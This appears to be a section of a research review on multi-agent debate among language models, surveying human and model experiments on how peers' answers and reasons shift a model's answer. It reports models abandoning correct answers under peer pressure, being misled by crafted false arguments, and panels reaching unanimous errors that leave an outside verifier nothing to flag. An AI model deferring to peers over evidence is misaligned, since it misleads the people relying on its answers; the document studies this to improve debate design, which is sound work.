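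1. A coordinator sends a question to several experts, who each answer privately.
2. The coordinator returns an anonymous summary, such as the median and the range of the middle half of the answers.
3. Each expert reads the summary and may revise their estimate.
4. In later rounds, the coordinator asks for reasons, especially from experts whose estimates are far from the others, and circulates these anonymously with the new summary.
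5. After a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers stop changing much, the coordinator takes the median as the group's answer.

Anonymity removes much of the face-to-face pressure in Asch's experiments, and the private first estimate keeps the earliest speaker from anchoring everyone else. But the first three steps protect only the first answers. The average-only condition in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment closely resembles those steps, and its estimates still converged without a significant gain in accuracy.

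*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of a version of Delphi. People influenced one another substantially, even on purely logical questions, although they were anonymous and received little information. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who had been willing to say they were undecided. This suggests that forcing every debater to commit to an answer in the first round could be harmful, because it hides which debaters are unsure.

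The fourth step, passing on reasons as well as numbers, has varying effects. One view is that groups should combine numbers when they make predictions but exchange arguments when they solve problems. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, point to later work on why open discussion sometimes does better than an exchange of numbers and sometimes worse. Their own explanation is that discussion gives talkative or persuasive people more influence, while Delphi keeps influence more equal.

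### Experiments in which exchange helped

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that exchanging numbers alone can improve a group's estimate. They placed people in networks of 40. Each person first answered independently, then revised after learning about their connections' estimates. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one person had far more than the rest. A control group revised without any social information.

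The group's average became more accurate in the equal networks. In the unequal networks, the result depended on whether the central person was accurate, as Becker's dissertation of the same title (2018) explains.

An average can improve in an equal network if people with better first estimates revise less. In the example above, if the person who guessed 90 doesn't move and the others move halfway, the estimates become 90, 130 and 150, and the average falls from 130 to 123. If the person who guessed 170 is the one who doesn't move, the average rises to 137. When accurate people revise less, the truth has the same kind of advantage that separates the favorable theories of debate from the neutral one.

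In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 audience members at an event in Buenos Aires to privately answer eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to discuss and agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone, which gave the researchers second answers to the other four questions without discussion.

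Discussion reduced individual error by 31 percent. On the undiscussed questions, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3 percent, so answering a second time explains little of the gain. In the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates.

Navajas and colleagues tested whether the groups might simply have combined their numbers using a rule, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. None of the seven rules they tested was as accurate as the groups' actual answers. In a laboratory repetition with 100 students, participants rated six descriptions of how they had reached agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" received the highest average rating, 7.7 out of 10. This supports the idea that reasons helped,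 though it relies on participants' own accounts of their discussions.

The benefit came from combining several separate discussions. A single group's answer was not detectably better than the average of its five members' private estimates. Discussion made estimates more similar within each group but more different between groups. Taking revised estimates from people in different groups reduced error by a further 26 percent compared with taking the same number from people in one group. Most consensus debates resemble a single group, so the closest equivalent to the successful procedure would be to run several separate debates, with no answers shared between them, and combine their results.

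### Why the results differ

| | Lorenz and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | Navajas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 12 | 40 | 5 |
| What people exchanged | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers and spoken reasons |
| Group estimate afterwards | No significant improvement | Better in equal networks | Better when several groups were combined |

Sharing reasons cannot alone explain the difference, because Becker and colleagues found an improvement when participants didn't share any. Equal access to information cannot explain it either, because everyone in Lorenz and colleagues' groups saw the same numbers.

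Almaatouq and colleagues reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of unequal influence depended on how the first estimates were distributed. Unequal influence made the group's average less accurate when the estimates were roughly bell-shaped, but tended to improve it when a few people had guessed far too high. Extreme guesses distort a simple average, but an influential person chosen at random is unlikely to have made one.

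Whether sharing appears to help can therefore depend on how the estimates are combined. Extreme guesses greatly distort an ordinary average of estimates like those of Swiss population density, so any process that moderates them will help. The geometric mean already reduces their effect before anyone talks, so sharing has less to correct.

### Limits of the comparison with AI models

Most of these results concern numerical estimates, while AI debates often concern questions with one right answer and several wrong ones. If one person guesses too high and another too low, both can improve by moving toward each other, but debaters who disagree about whether a coat costs $96 or $100 gain nothing by settling on $98. The estimation questions also differ from hidden-profile tasks, in which each group member holds facts that the others need.

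Copies of one model, unlike most groups of people, may all make the same mistake before they see each other's answers. If every copy gives the same wrong estimate, diversity in the equation above is zero and the group's error equals the individual error. A blind first round then has no diversity to preserve. Running several separate debates may not help either, because each could start with the same misconception.

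Models may also conform for different reasons than people do. Asch's students could worry about looking foolish, and anonymity addresses that worry. Removing name labels also reduced conformity in most of Choi, Zhu and Li's tests, but this does not show that the models conformed for a similar reason.

People may be better than some models at recognizing a good argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference between human and AI judges. The success of five people talking for a minute in Buenos Aires is therefore weak evidence that five copies of a model would benefit from reading each other's reasoning.

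## Experiments that vary what a model sees of its peers' answers

Researchers can give a language model the same question and the same first answer as often as they like, change only what it sees from its peers, and compare its second answers. They can't do this with people, who can't forget what a group has told them.

Three studies from 2026 varied what a model sees of its peers' answers. Shu had seven different models judge computer code, and Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer exam questions. Batra and colleagues, in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how far peers' messages shifted the preferences of three small open models.

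### A panel that agreed after one round

Shu's seven judges were models from seven different companies. They judged 600 short programs written by other models, and Shu established the right verdicts by running each program on a full set of tests. The judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three debate rounds, every judge then saw its six peers' latest verdicts, with a short excerpt of reasoning from each, and voted again. The peers' messages were anonymous and appeared in random order.

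On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the judges were unanimous 39.5 percent of the time in the blind round and 95.2 percent one round later. Two more rounds raised this to 99.3 percent. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 percent, a difference of two programs. Excluding a few ties, 96.3 percent of the verdict changes in the first debate round were toward the majority the judge had just seen. In a smaller test on 141 math problems, unanimity similarly rose from 73.8 to 97.2 percent in one round.

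The panel's errors also became harder to find. In the blind round, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, but the vote was split on 16 of them, so an observer could have picked those out for a closer look. After three debate rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all seven judges agreed on every one of them, compared with 8 unanimous errors in the blind round.

Shu then tested whether an outside verifier could still correct the panel. The verifier ran each program on a fifth of its tests and voted in place of one judge. Replacing one of seven votes can change the outcome only if the vote is four to three. Before the debate, the panel had split this way on ten programs. Shu replaced each judge in turn on each program, for a total of 2,037 substitutions. Eight of these, involving only two programs, changed the panel's decision, and all eight were corrections. After one round of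 debate, two four-to-three votes remained, and no substitution changed a decision. Later rounds had no four-to-three votes, so replacing one judge could not have changed any decision, however accurate the verifier was.

A verifier that can overrule the whole panel could still act after a debate, but it would no longer have the panel's disagreement to guide it. When Shu let the verifier overrule only close votes, every change it made before the debate was a correction, and it never had a chance to act afterwards. When Shu let it overrule any vote after the debate, two thirds of its changes were mistakes, because a fifth of the tests can miss a bug.

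These figures describe the easier half of the programs, so how the panel would have debated the hardest ones remains unknown. Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge's response contained no readable verdict, which left 323 programs after the first debate round, then 300, then 291. Of the programs lost in the first debate round, 31.1 percent had split the judges four to three in the blind round, compared with 3.7 percent of those that remained. Comparing the blind votes on all 600 programs with later votes on only the remaining programs would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points, so Shu compared the same programs throughout. One judge was involved in 256 of the 277 losses in the first debate round. With that judge excluded, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4 to 95.3 percent, but that analysis covers only 298 programs.

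### How much changes without any peers

Shu ran three controls, one of them a second look, to find out how much of the rise in unanimity came from the peers. Each control started from the same blind votes and covered the 280 programs that were usable in every condition.

| What each judge saw before voting again | Programs with a unanimous verdict | Share of the full debate's rise |
|---|---|---|
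| (Blind round) | 43.2% | |
| Nothing from peers (second look) | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasoning excerpts | 93.9% | 100% |

Four fifths of the rise in unanimity happened even when judges saw none of their peers' answers, possibly because many of the dissenting votes were slips. The majority was right on more than nine in ten of these programs, so a judge that caught its own mistake would usually then agree with the others.

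Hao and colleagues found a large second-look effect too. They gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from law to physics, to five copies of GPT-4o, which disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered 1,040 of the disputed questions again. The copies changed their answers 37 percent of the time on a second look alone, 46.9 percent when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6 percent when they saw the reasoning as well. Of the changes made after seeing only peers' answers, 55 percent came from copies that had also changed their answer on the second look, though not always to the same one.

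The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. On the same set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer in 11.9 percent of second looks and Qwen3-Plus in 74.1 percent. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' answers, its rate fell to 47.8 percent. The effect also depends on the prompt's wording. In a separate test on difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when asked to answer "again" and 16.7 percent when asked to "reconsider". A second look therefore works as a control only if its wording matches that of the debate prompt.

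On the disputed questions, the second look raised the average copy's accuracy from 36.9 to 42.2 percent. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found almost no such benefit on short factual questions. Tran collected 81 wrong answers that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had repeated when asked again. Further requests corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. When the user stated the right answer, the model corrected between 75 and 95 percent of them. The comparison is biased against the second look, because Tran's prompt told the model to keep its answer unless it was sure of a mistake, and the sample left out any error that the first repeat had fixed. Still, a second look cannot supply a fact the model doesn't have, although it does give the model a chance to redo a faulty calculation.

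In some tasks, seeing a peer's answer turns far more of a model's right answers wrong than reconsidering alone does. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model its own evidence, such as a description of a database, and in some conditions also another model's draft answer. On database queries, GPT-4o-mini went from right to wrong 17 times when it saw the draft, and twice when it had the same number of attempts but no draft.

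### What a bare answer adds

Shu's judges changed between 10.4 and 11.8 percent of their verdicts in all four conditions, whether or not they saw their peers' answers. Seeing those answers mainly affected the direction of the changes.

The random-verdict control shows this most clearly. For each program, Shu generated a panel of random peer verdicts. Each verdict had an 82 percent chance of being "correct", the same share as among the real verdicts, regardless of the program. Each came with a stock sentence, such as a statement that the solution appeared to implement the required logic. The panel contained no information about the program, yet 89.5 percent of the judges' flips went toward the random majority. The judges were unanimous less often than after a second look, presumably because the random verdicts drew some of them away from the answer they would otherwise have converged on.

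The judges differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. On the programs usable with both real and random peer verdicts, one judge flipped 0.7 percent of the time after seeing the real verdicts, and another flipped 26.1 percent of the time. The seven judges ranked in almost the same order when the verdicts were random, so designers might be able to identify the models most likely to flip by showing them made-up verdicts, without running real peers. With only seven models, the evidence for this is tentative.

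A peer's answer is evidence, so following it can be reasonable. To find out how often it helps, Hao and colleagues looked at copies that had kept their answer on the second look. When these copies saw only the peers' answers, 29.3 percent adopted one. Of these 960 adoptions, 349 were beneficial, 295 were harmful and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

This near balance arises partly because wrong copies had few chances to see the right answer. About half of them had no peer with the right answer, and only 11 percent faced a correct majority. Hao and colleagues therefore compared wrong copies that had at least one right peer with copies that were initially right, adjusting for how many peers shared each copy's answer. In this comparison, 33.1 percent of the wrong copies adopted the right answer and 24.4 percent of the right copies adopted a wrong one. GPT-4o therefore had only a little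 of the asymmetry in favor of the truth that the more hopeful theories of debate require.

In another test, a lone right answer still had little effect. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrong and constructed the answers of four peers. The model reached the right answer 5.6 percent of the time when no peer was right, 14.0 percent when one was, 61.2 percent when two were and 89.2 percent when three were. When an answer comes without reasoning, a model has little to judge it by except how many peers gave it.

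### What reasons add

Seeing reasons should let a reader judge an answer by something other than its popularity. In Shu's experiment, adding excerpts of reasoning raised unanimity by 4.3 percentage points over showing the real verdicts alone, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 8.1 points. The judges were unanimous on 18 programs only when they saw reasons and on 6 only when they didn't. Even this small increase may not be due to persuasion, since the excerpts also made the prompts longer and changed their layout.

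Hao and colleagues measured accuracy on all 4,900 questions, counting the blind answers wherever the copies had agreed from the start.

| Group decision | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the blind answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after a second look | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

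Full sharing used 57 percent more text than a second look, and the group was exactly as accurate. Compared with the second look, full sharing corrected 107 majority decisions and made 107 others wrong. Individual copies were 3.7 points more accurate on the disputed questions with full sharing than after the second look, but a copy that joins an already correct majority raises the average without changing the vote.

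The adoption rates help explain why the group gained nothing. After the same adjustment as before, reasons raised both beneficial adoption, from 33.1 to 40.4 percent, and harmful adoption, from 24.4 to 32.1 percent. The messages became more persuasive, but the advantage of right answers over wrong ones remained a little over 8 points.

The unadjusted rates show where reasons had the most effect. Each reader had four peers, and the table groups readers by how many of those peers had given the same answer.

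| Peers who shared the reader's answer | Right readers who took a wrong answer: answers only | With reasons | Wrong readers who took the right answer: answers only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

When only the reader had the right answer, it nearly always abandoned that answer after reading the others' reasoning. The last row describes the opposite situation, in which one peer had the right answer and the other three shared the reader's mistake. Full sharing made the reader slightly less likely to correct itself in that case. It showed the reader the one good argument, but also three explanations supporting its own error.

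#### How persuasive a wrong answer can be

To see what makes a false message convincing, Hao and colleagues fixed one wrong answer per question and varied only how a single peer presented it. They told the reader that its own previous answer was the right one, then showed it one of four messages:

- the wrong answer alone
- the wrong answer with a claim that it was correct
- the wrong answer with generic text that did not address the question, for instance that the option "fits the overall context"
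- the wrong answer with a plausible but false argument about that particular question.

In one of the false arguments, a patient's widespread sinus and ear symptoms supposedly pointed to an immune disorder. The researchers gave the same 500 cases and the same messages to two other models.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
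| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a specific false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The specific false argument misled all three models the most. Generic text also misled GPT-4o, had about the same effect on Qwen3-Plus as the bare claim, and made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the answer. GPT-4o may therefore have treated the generic text as support, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated it as a warning sign. The messages also grew longer from one condition to the next, so length could account for some of the differences.

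None of these rates applies to ordinary debates. Hao and colleagues drew the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading its peers' answers. In about half of the cases, the "previous answer" in the prompt was not the one the model had given. In a much broader sample of questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, it abandoned its answer only 5 percent of the time when it saw that three of its four peers had chosen the same wrong option.

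Gong and colleagues found that telling a model exactly where a draft answer had gone wrong improved accuracy more than any other message they tried, which suggests that this kind of reason is worth passing on. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help. They had to know the right answers to write the most useful message, but it has the same form as the short critique in the coat example.

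#### Measuring a change in preference

A model can move toward a peer's answer without going far enough to flip. Batra and colleagues measured such movements in Qwen3.5-9B and two other models. Before it writes anything, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. The researchers let a model read its peers' messages, made it choose an option immediately, and compared the probability of the peer's answer, $Y$, with that of the model's own previous answer, $X$:

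$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X).$$

The result is the natural logarithm of the odds favoring the peer's answer over the other answer, measured in logits. At zero logits, the model gives both answers equal probability. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Compared with a second look, the peers' bare answers moved Qwen by 0.59 logits, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. The peers' reasoning without the final answer line moved it by 1.31 logits (a factor of 3.7), and the complete messages moved it by 1.95 logits (a factor of 7). Reasoning accounted for 69 percent of the combined effect of the two parts, and the share was similar for knowledge questions, moral questions and questions about whether to refuse a request. For Gemma, another of the three models, the share was 60 percent.

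Reasons often reveal the answer, as in the coat example, so part of the 1.31 logits may be the effect of the answer. The figure also doesn't measure whether the reader moved toward the truth.

### Why reasons look weak in one experiment and strong in another

Peers' reasons contributed 8.5 percent of the rise in unanimity in Shu's experiment, but about two thirds of the influence in Batra and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

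| | Unanimity among judges | Preference of one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether all seven judges agree | How far the odds between two answers move |
| Starting point | The blind round | A second look |
| Cases | All usable programs, including those with no disagreement | Only readers with a peer who disagreed |
| Reasoning shown | Up to 400 characters from each of six peers | Whole responses from two peers |
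| Task | Is this program correct? | Questions on knowledge, morals and safety |
| Models | Seven models from different companies | Copies of one small model |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of baseline. Shu's 8.5 percent is a share of the whole rise since the blind round, most of which occurred without seeing peers' answers. If the baseline is instead the second look, as it was for Batra and colleagues, seeing peers' answers raised unanimity by 10.4 points, from 83.6 to 93.9 percent (figures are rounded). Verdicts contributed 6.1 of those points and reasons contributed 4.3, or about 40 percent of the increase.

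Reasons could also add little in Shu's experiment, because the judges saw them in addition to the verdicts, and the verdicts alone had already produced agreement on 251 of the 280 programs. The judges agreed on 18 of the remaining 29 once they also saw reasons. Batra and colleagues tested reasoning by itself, in cases where a peer disagreed and the reader had at most one ally. Hao and colleagues found that reasons had the greatest effect on readers with so few allies.

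Counting verdicts can also hide a difference in influence. Suppose a reader gives its own answer a probability of 60 percent and its peer's answer 40 percent. A push of 0.59 logits raises the peer's answer to 55 percent, and a push of 1.31 logits raises it to 71 percent. The reader flips in both cases, so a count of flips would not distinguish the two pushes. If the reader starts at 90 to 10, the same pushes raise the peer's answer to 17 and 29 percent, and neither causes a flip. The two pushes lead to different verdicts only for readers in between. At 75 to 25, for example, the stronger push raises the peer's answer to 55 percent and the weaker one raises it to only 38 percent.

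Hao and colleagues' results support this explanation, because both patterns appear with the same model, GPT-4o. Adding reasons to the peers' answers raised its flip rate by only 3.7 points across all disputed questions. But in the selected cases, adding a specific false argument to a bare wrong answer raised adoption by 22.6 points.

The remaining differences probably matter too, but nobody has tested them one at a time. A 400-character excerpt may end before the argument reaches its point. Six matching verdicts may sway a model so much that reasons add little, which is less likely with only two peers. The type of question looks less important, at least for Qwen, since the share due to reasoning hardly varied between subjects. The choice of model clearly affects the result, as the three columns for the false arguments show. Shu suggests repeating the experiment with excerpts of equal length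 and with reasons shuffled between programs, to separate the effect of what the reasons say from the effect of having more text.

Designers cannot preserve disagreement by withholding reasons, because most of it disappears when debaters see only each other's answers, or even when they just look at the question again. But sharing reasons can still determine which answer a wavering debater prefers, and the debater may be right or wrong to follow them.

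### When the reader makes up its mind

Batra and colleagues tested whether debaters weigh their peers' arguments step by step, in which case their answers would take shape as they wrote out their reasoning. When a model had changed its answer, they went back and forced it to answer after it had read its peers' messages but before it wrote anything.

| | Already at its later answer, after reading peers | Already at its later answer, on a second look |
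|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two thirds of the flips after an exchange, the model had settled on its new answer before it wrote any explanation, so the explanation may justify a choice already made. A designer who finds a careful argument for the new answer in the transcript can't conclude that the argument led to it.

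An early preference doesn't prove that the later reasoning had no role, since the model might have changed its answer if it had found a flaw. One control test is also hard to interpret. When the researchers inserted neutral filler before the forced answer, the gap between the two conditions remained. When they inserted reasoning that the model had written about a different question, the gap shrank from 43 points to 4.6. They take this to mean that unrelated reasoning removes the effect of peers. But most of the shrinkage came from the second-look condition, where the share of early matches rose from 22 to 48 percent, and it isn't clear why unrelated text would cause that rise.

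### Text that carries the reader's own name

Batra and colleagues also tested the effect of the label that marks a debater's own previous response. They swapped the text of that response with that of a peer who disagreed and left the labels in place. The models shifted toward whatever text was labelled as their own, by 0.75 logits in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. For Qwen, the label on a message had a larger effect than a peer's bare answer.

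Two other studies had similar results. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that models gave up their answers 7.1 points more often, on average, when the prompt attributed a counterargument to their own earlier work than when it named no author. The difference was 18.7 points for the smallest Qwen model and 2.9 for the largest, so the effect may fade in more capable models. When Kumaran and colleagues told a model that the first answer in its prompt came from a different model, that answer no longer made it more reluctant to change its mind.

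This helps explain why a debater is less easily swayed by its peers when it can see its own first answer. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, a model given advice that contradicted its first answer changed that answer 85.0 percent of the time when it could not see it, and 39.2 percent of the time when it could.

Other results suggest that the protection is unreliable. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports that models rated an answer only 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt said it was their own, and were equally willing to correct it. Gong and colleagues let a model answer alone before it saw another model's draft, but wrong drafts misled it as much as when it had not answered first. Their drafts included reasoning, while Kumaran and colleagues showed the model only an answer and the adviser's stated accuracy. A recorded answer may help a model resist an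 answer without reasoning but not one with it. No experiment has compared the two directly.

Stored first answers are more reliably useful outside the debate than in it. A designer can use them to send disputed cases to a verifier, regardless of how the debaters later respond to each other.

### Telling debaters not to conform

To discourage debaters from giving in to their peers, Hao and colleagues added a paragraph to the answer-only prompt. They asked the model to re-evaluate the question independently and told it, "Do not change your answer merely because other agents selected a different option." The model was to switch only if it could name a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong and the alternative was better.

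The researchers first tried this on copies that had started with the right answer and kept it on a second look. Among the fifth of these most at risk of giving in, harmful adoption fell from 52.7 to 39.1 percent, and accuracy rose by 14.6 points. But the researchers used the answer key to choose these copies, which isn't possible when the right answer is unknown.

They then chose copies using only information available in a real debate, such as the model's confidence and the number of peers on each side. This information predicted fairly well which copies would adopt a peer's answer, but was much worse at predicting which adoptions would be harmful. In the fifth of cases with the highest predicted risk of adoption, the warning made debaters switch answers less often but no more selectively. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 points, beneficial adoption by 2.1 points, and switches from one wrong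 answer to another by 5.5 points. Accuracy showed no detectable change.

Some newer models may not need such a warning. In Qian's experiment, models including three from the GPT-5.6 family debated political and social questions, and in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons a model ended with the option it had chosen at the start. When told to stress-test each other's positions, the models argued more but still rarely changed their choice. The questions had no right answer, so Qian's result can't show whether the same models would keep a correct answer under pressure, or abandon a wrong one when a peer explained the mistake.

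## What happens to answers and facts over several rounds of full sharing

After the first exchange, debaters read answers that their peers have already revised in response to one another. Following a whole debate can show whether this corrects mistakes or entrenches them, if there is a baseline. The most informative control has each debater reconsider its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others', but only some studies include one. The rest compare the final vote with a vote on the first answers, or with a single model's answer.

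### Right answers lost during debate

Wynn and colleagues ran two rounds of full sharing in ten groups of three, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared the final vote with a vote on the first answers and had no second-look control. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups. It fell in seven on a broad multiple-choice exam and in four on grade-school math, where the other six improved. Many of the smaller changes were within the margin of error.

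The largest loss and the largest gain were both on the exam. A group made up of the two weaker models fell from 40 to 28 percent, while a group with one copy of each model rose from 57.8 to 63.4 percent. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 percent, so even the improved group did much worse than its best member.

Across all the debates, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the imbalance was worse in the second round. Such counts can make debaters look less discerning than they are, because a group that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and debaters abandon 10 percent of the right answers and correct 30 percent of the wrong ones. Eight answers become wrong and six become right, even though debaters are three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

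Wynn and colleagues also tried to give the models a stronger incentive to be correct by telling each one that it would receive a payoff only for a correct answer and should maximize its total. Harmful flips did not become less common, and in many cases they increased.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, followed two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, over five rounds. They selected debates in which the debaters initially disagreed and at least one was right, then counted how often the group failed to agree unanimously on the right answer by the end. On common-sense questions, two copies of Llama failed in 86.4 percent of these debates and three copies in 49.4 percent. These failures include debates that ended in disagreement as well as those that ended in agreement on a wrong answer.

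They also had another model, GPT-5-mini, rate how far each debater echoed its peers without reasoning of its own. The ratings were lowest in the first round of debate and rose later, so Yao and colleagues recommended stopping after two or three rounds. Debaters with higher ratings also abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902 across the groups. Part of that correlation comes from the rating itself, because they had instructed GPT-5-mini to look for debaters that changed their responses to match others.

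The only baseline in this study was a single model, so the study can't show that peers caused the changes or that debate caused the improvements. Three copies of Qwen scored 72.1 percent on a difficult exam, compared with 66.5 percent for one copy, but a vote without debate might have done as well.

Yao and colleagues also gave debaters one of eight instructions, which ranged from acting as a "troublemaker" who puts accuracy above agreement to acting as a "peacemaker" who tries to please the others. Groups tended to do worst when all their members were agreeable. But when the debaters were copies of one model, even the best instructions hardly improved results compared with giving none. Two copies of Qwen scored between 82.0 and 83.9 percent on common-sense questions, depending on their instructions, and 83.6 percent without instructions.

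### When debaters can check each other's arguments

Debate looked much more useful in the logic puzzles that Wu and colleagues gave to groups of three models. In each puzzle, several players make statements, and the models must work out whether each player is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The models discussed one player at a time and could revise their view of that player after each discussion.

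In four-player puzzles, the group's accuracy rose from 17.3 percent before the debate to 69.3 percent after it, and the average debater's accuracy rose from 35.3 to 77.1 percent. In eight-player puzzles, the group's accuracy rose from 3.3 to 36.0 percent.

One reason may be that a debater can often check an argument about these puzzles in a single step. In one puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is. Violet and Rachel must either both be telling the truth or both be lying, so Olivia's statement is false and she can't be a knight. A debater that had labeled her a knight can verify this without trusting the peer that pointed it out. Another model rated the arguments, and debaters that followed the ones it rated sounder ended up right more than 90 percent of the time.

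However, Wu and colleagues only compared results before and after the debate. The debate also made every model work through the puzzle player by player, with repeated chances to revise. Because the study had no condition in which the models did this alone, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from peers.

Wu and colleagues also report a strong effect of majority pressure. When the majority was wrong about a player, the weakest model in that majority corrected itself 3.6 percent of the time, while two stronger models did so 30.0 and 34.4 percent of the time. Models in a correct majority stayed right more than 97 percent of the time. The weakest model may have deferred more to the majority, but a weak model is also less able to find the right answer after getting it wrong. Corrections by models in a wrong majority were rare, but of all the changes that Wu and colleagues tracked, they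 were the most strongly associated with a correct final solution.

### Debate compared with repeated second looks

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared full sharing with two controls, using ten copies of one small model at a time. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Under full sharing, each copy saw the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In one control, copies saw only their own previous answers. In the other, they saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether the extra text alone made a difference.

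The math problems came from GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school problems with the numbers replaced by large, awkward ones. The exam questions covered subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The first column shows results for one model answering once, and the other columns show results for the vote of ten copies.

| Task and model | One answer | Second looks | Unrelated reasoning | Full sharing |
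|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Math, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Math, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Exam, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Exam, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Exam, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Qwen's accuracy on the math problems more than doubled with debate, but copies that never saw a peer's answer improved slightly more, so this gain is not evidence that debate helped. Full sharing scored below second looks in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama were too small to be conclusive. It also used two to three and a half times as much text.

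The low scores have different causes. On the exam, Qwen's copies converged too readily. On average, 90.1 percent of them agreed on the most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7 percent after second looks, and the vote was six points less accurate than after second looks. On the math problems, Ministral's copies agreed less after debate than after second looks (42.3 against 55.2 percent), so they can't simply have followed the majority. Copies with the right answer abandoned it 70 percent of the time after reading their peers' answers. The vote was right on only 20.7 percent of problems, although at least one copy had the right answer on 53.0 percent.

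Seeing nine other solutions seems to have disrupted Ministral's reasoning. The strict limit on response length may also have contributed. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised this limit for the exam because the lower one had caused many badly formatted answers in a trial run, especially from Ministral. With the higher limit, Ministral abandoned right answers only 14.8 percent of the time.

Showing each copy fewer peers did not solve the problem. On the math problems, Qwen adopted its peers' most common answer 69 percent of the time when it saw two peers and 73 percent when it saw nine. Debate was never more accurate than second looks.

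#### Three debaters, one opinion

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra and colleagues also matched each debate with the same number of second looks. They used three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and some debates lasted twelve rounds. The table gives the range across the three models for questions on which the three copies initially disagreed.

| After twelve rounds | Full sharing | Second looks |
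|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups | About 94–99% | About 36% |
| Effective independent voters | 1.02–1.07 | 1.70–2.10 |

Applying the earlier formula for three debaters to these figures gives a correlation between debaters' results of 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after second looks. After debate, the debaters had almost none of the independence that makes a vote useful. They may lose much of it early, since Shu's panel of seven different models was nearly unanimous after one round.

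In three-round debates, the final vote was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the first vote for Qwen and Gemma. Llama's gain of 0.5 points could have been due to chance. Debate was clearly more accurate than second looks only for Llama, which had become less accurate when it reconsidered alone. But unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after second looks for all three models, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

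When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, it settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time. A lone debater could sometimes persuade the other two.

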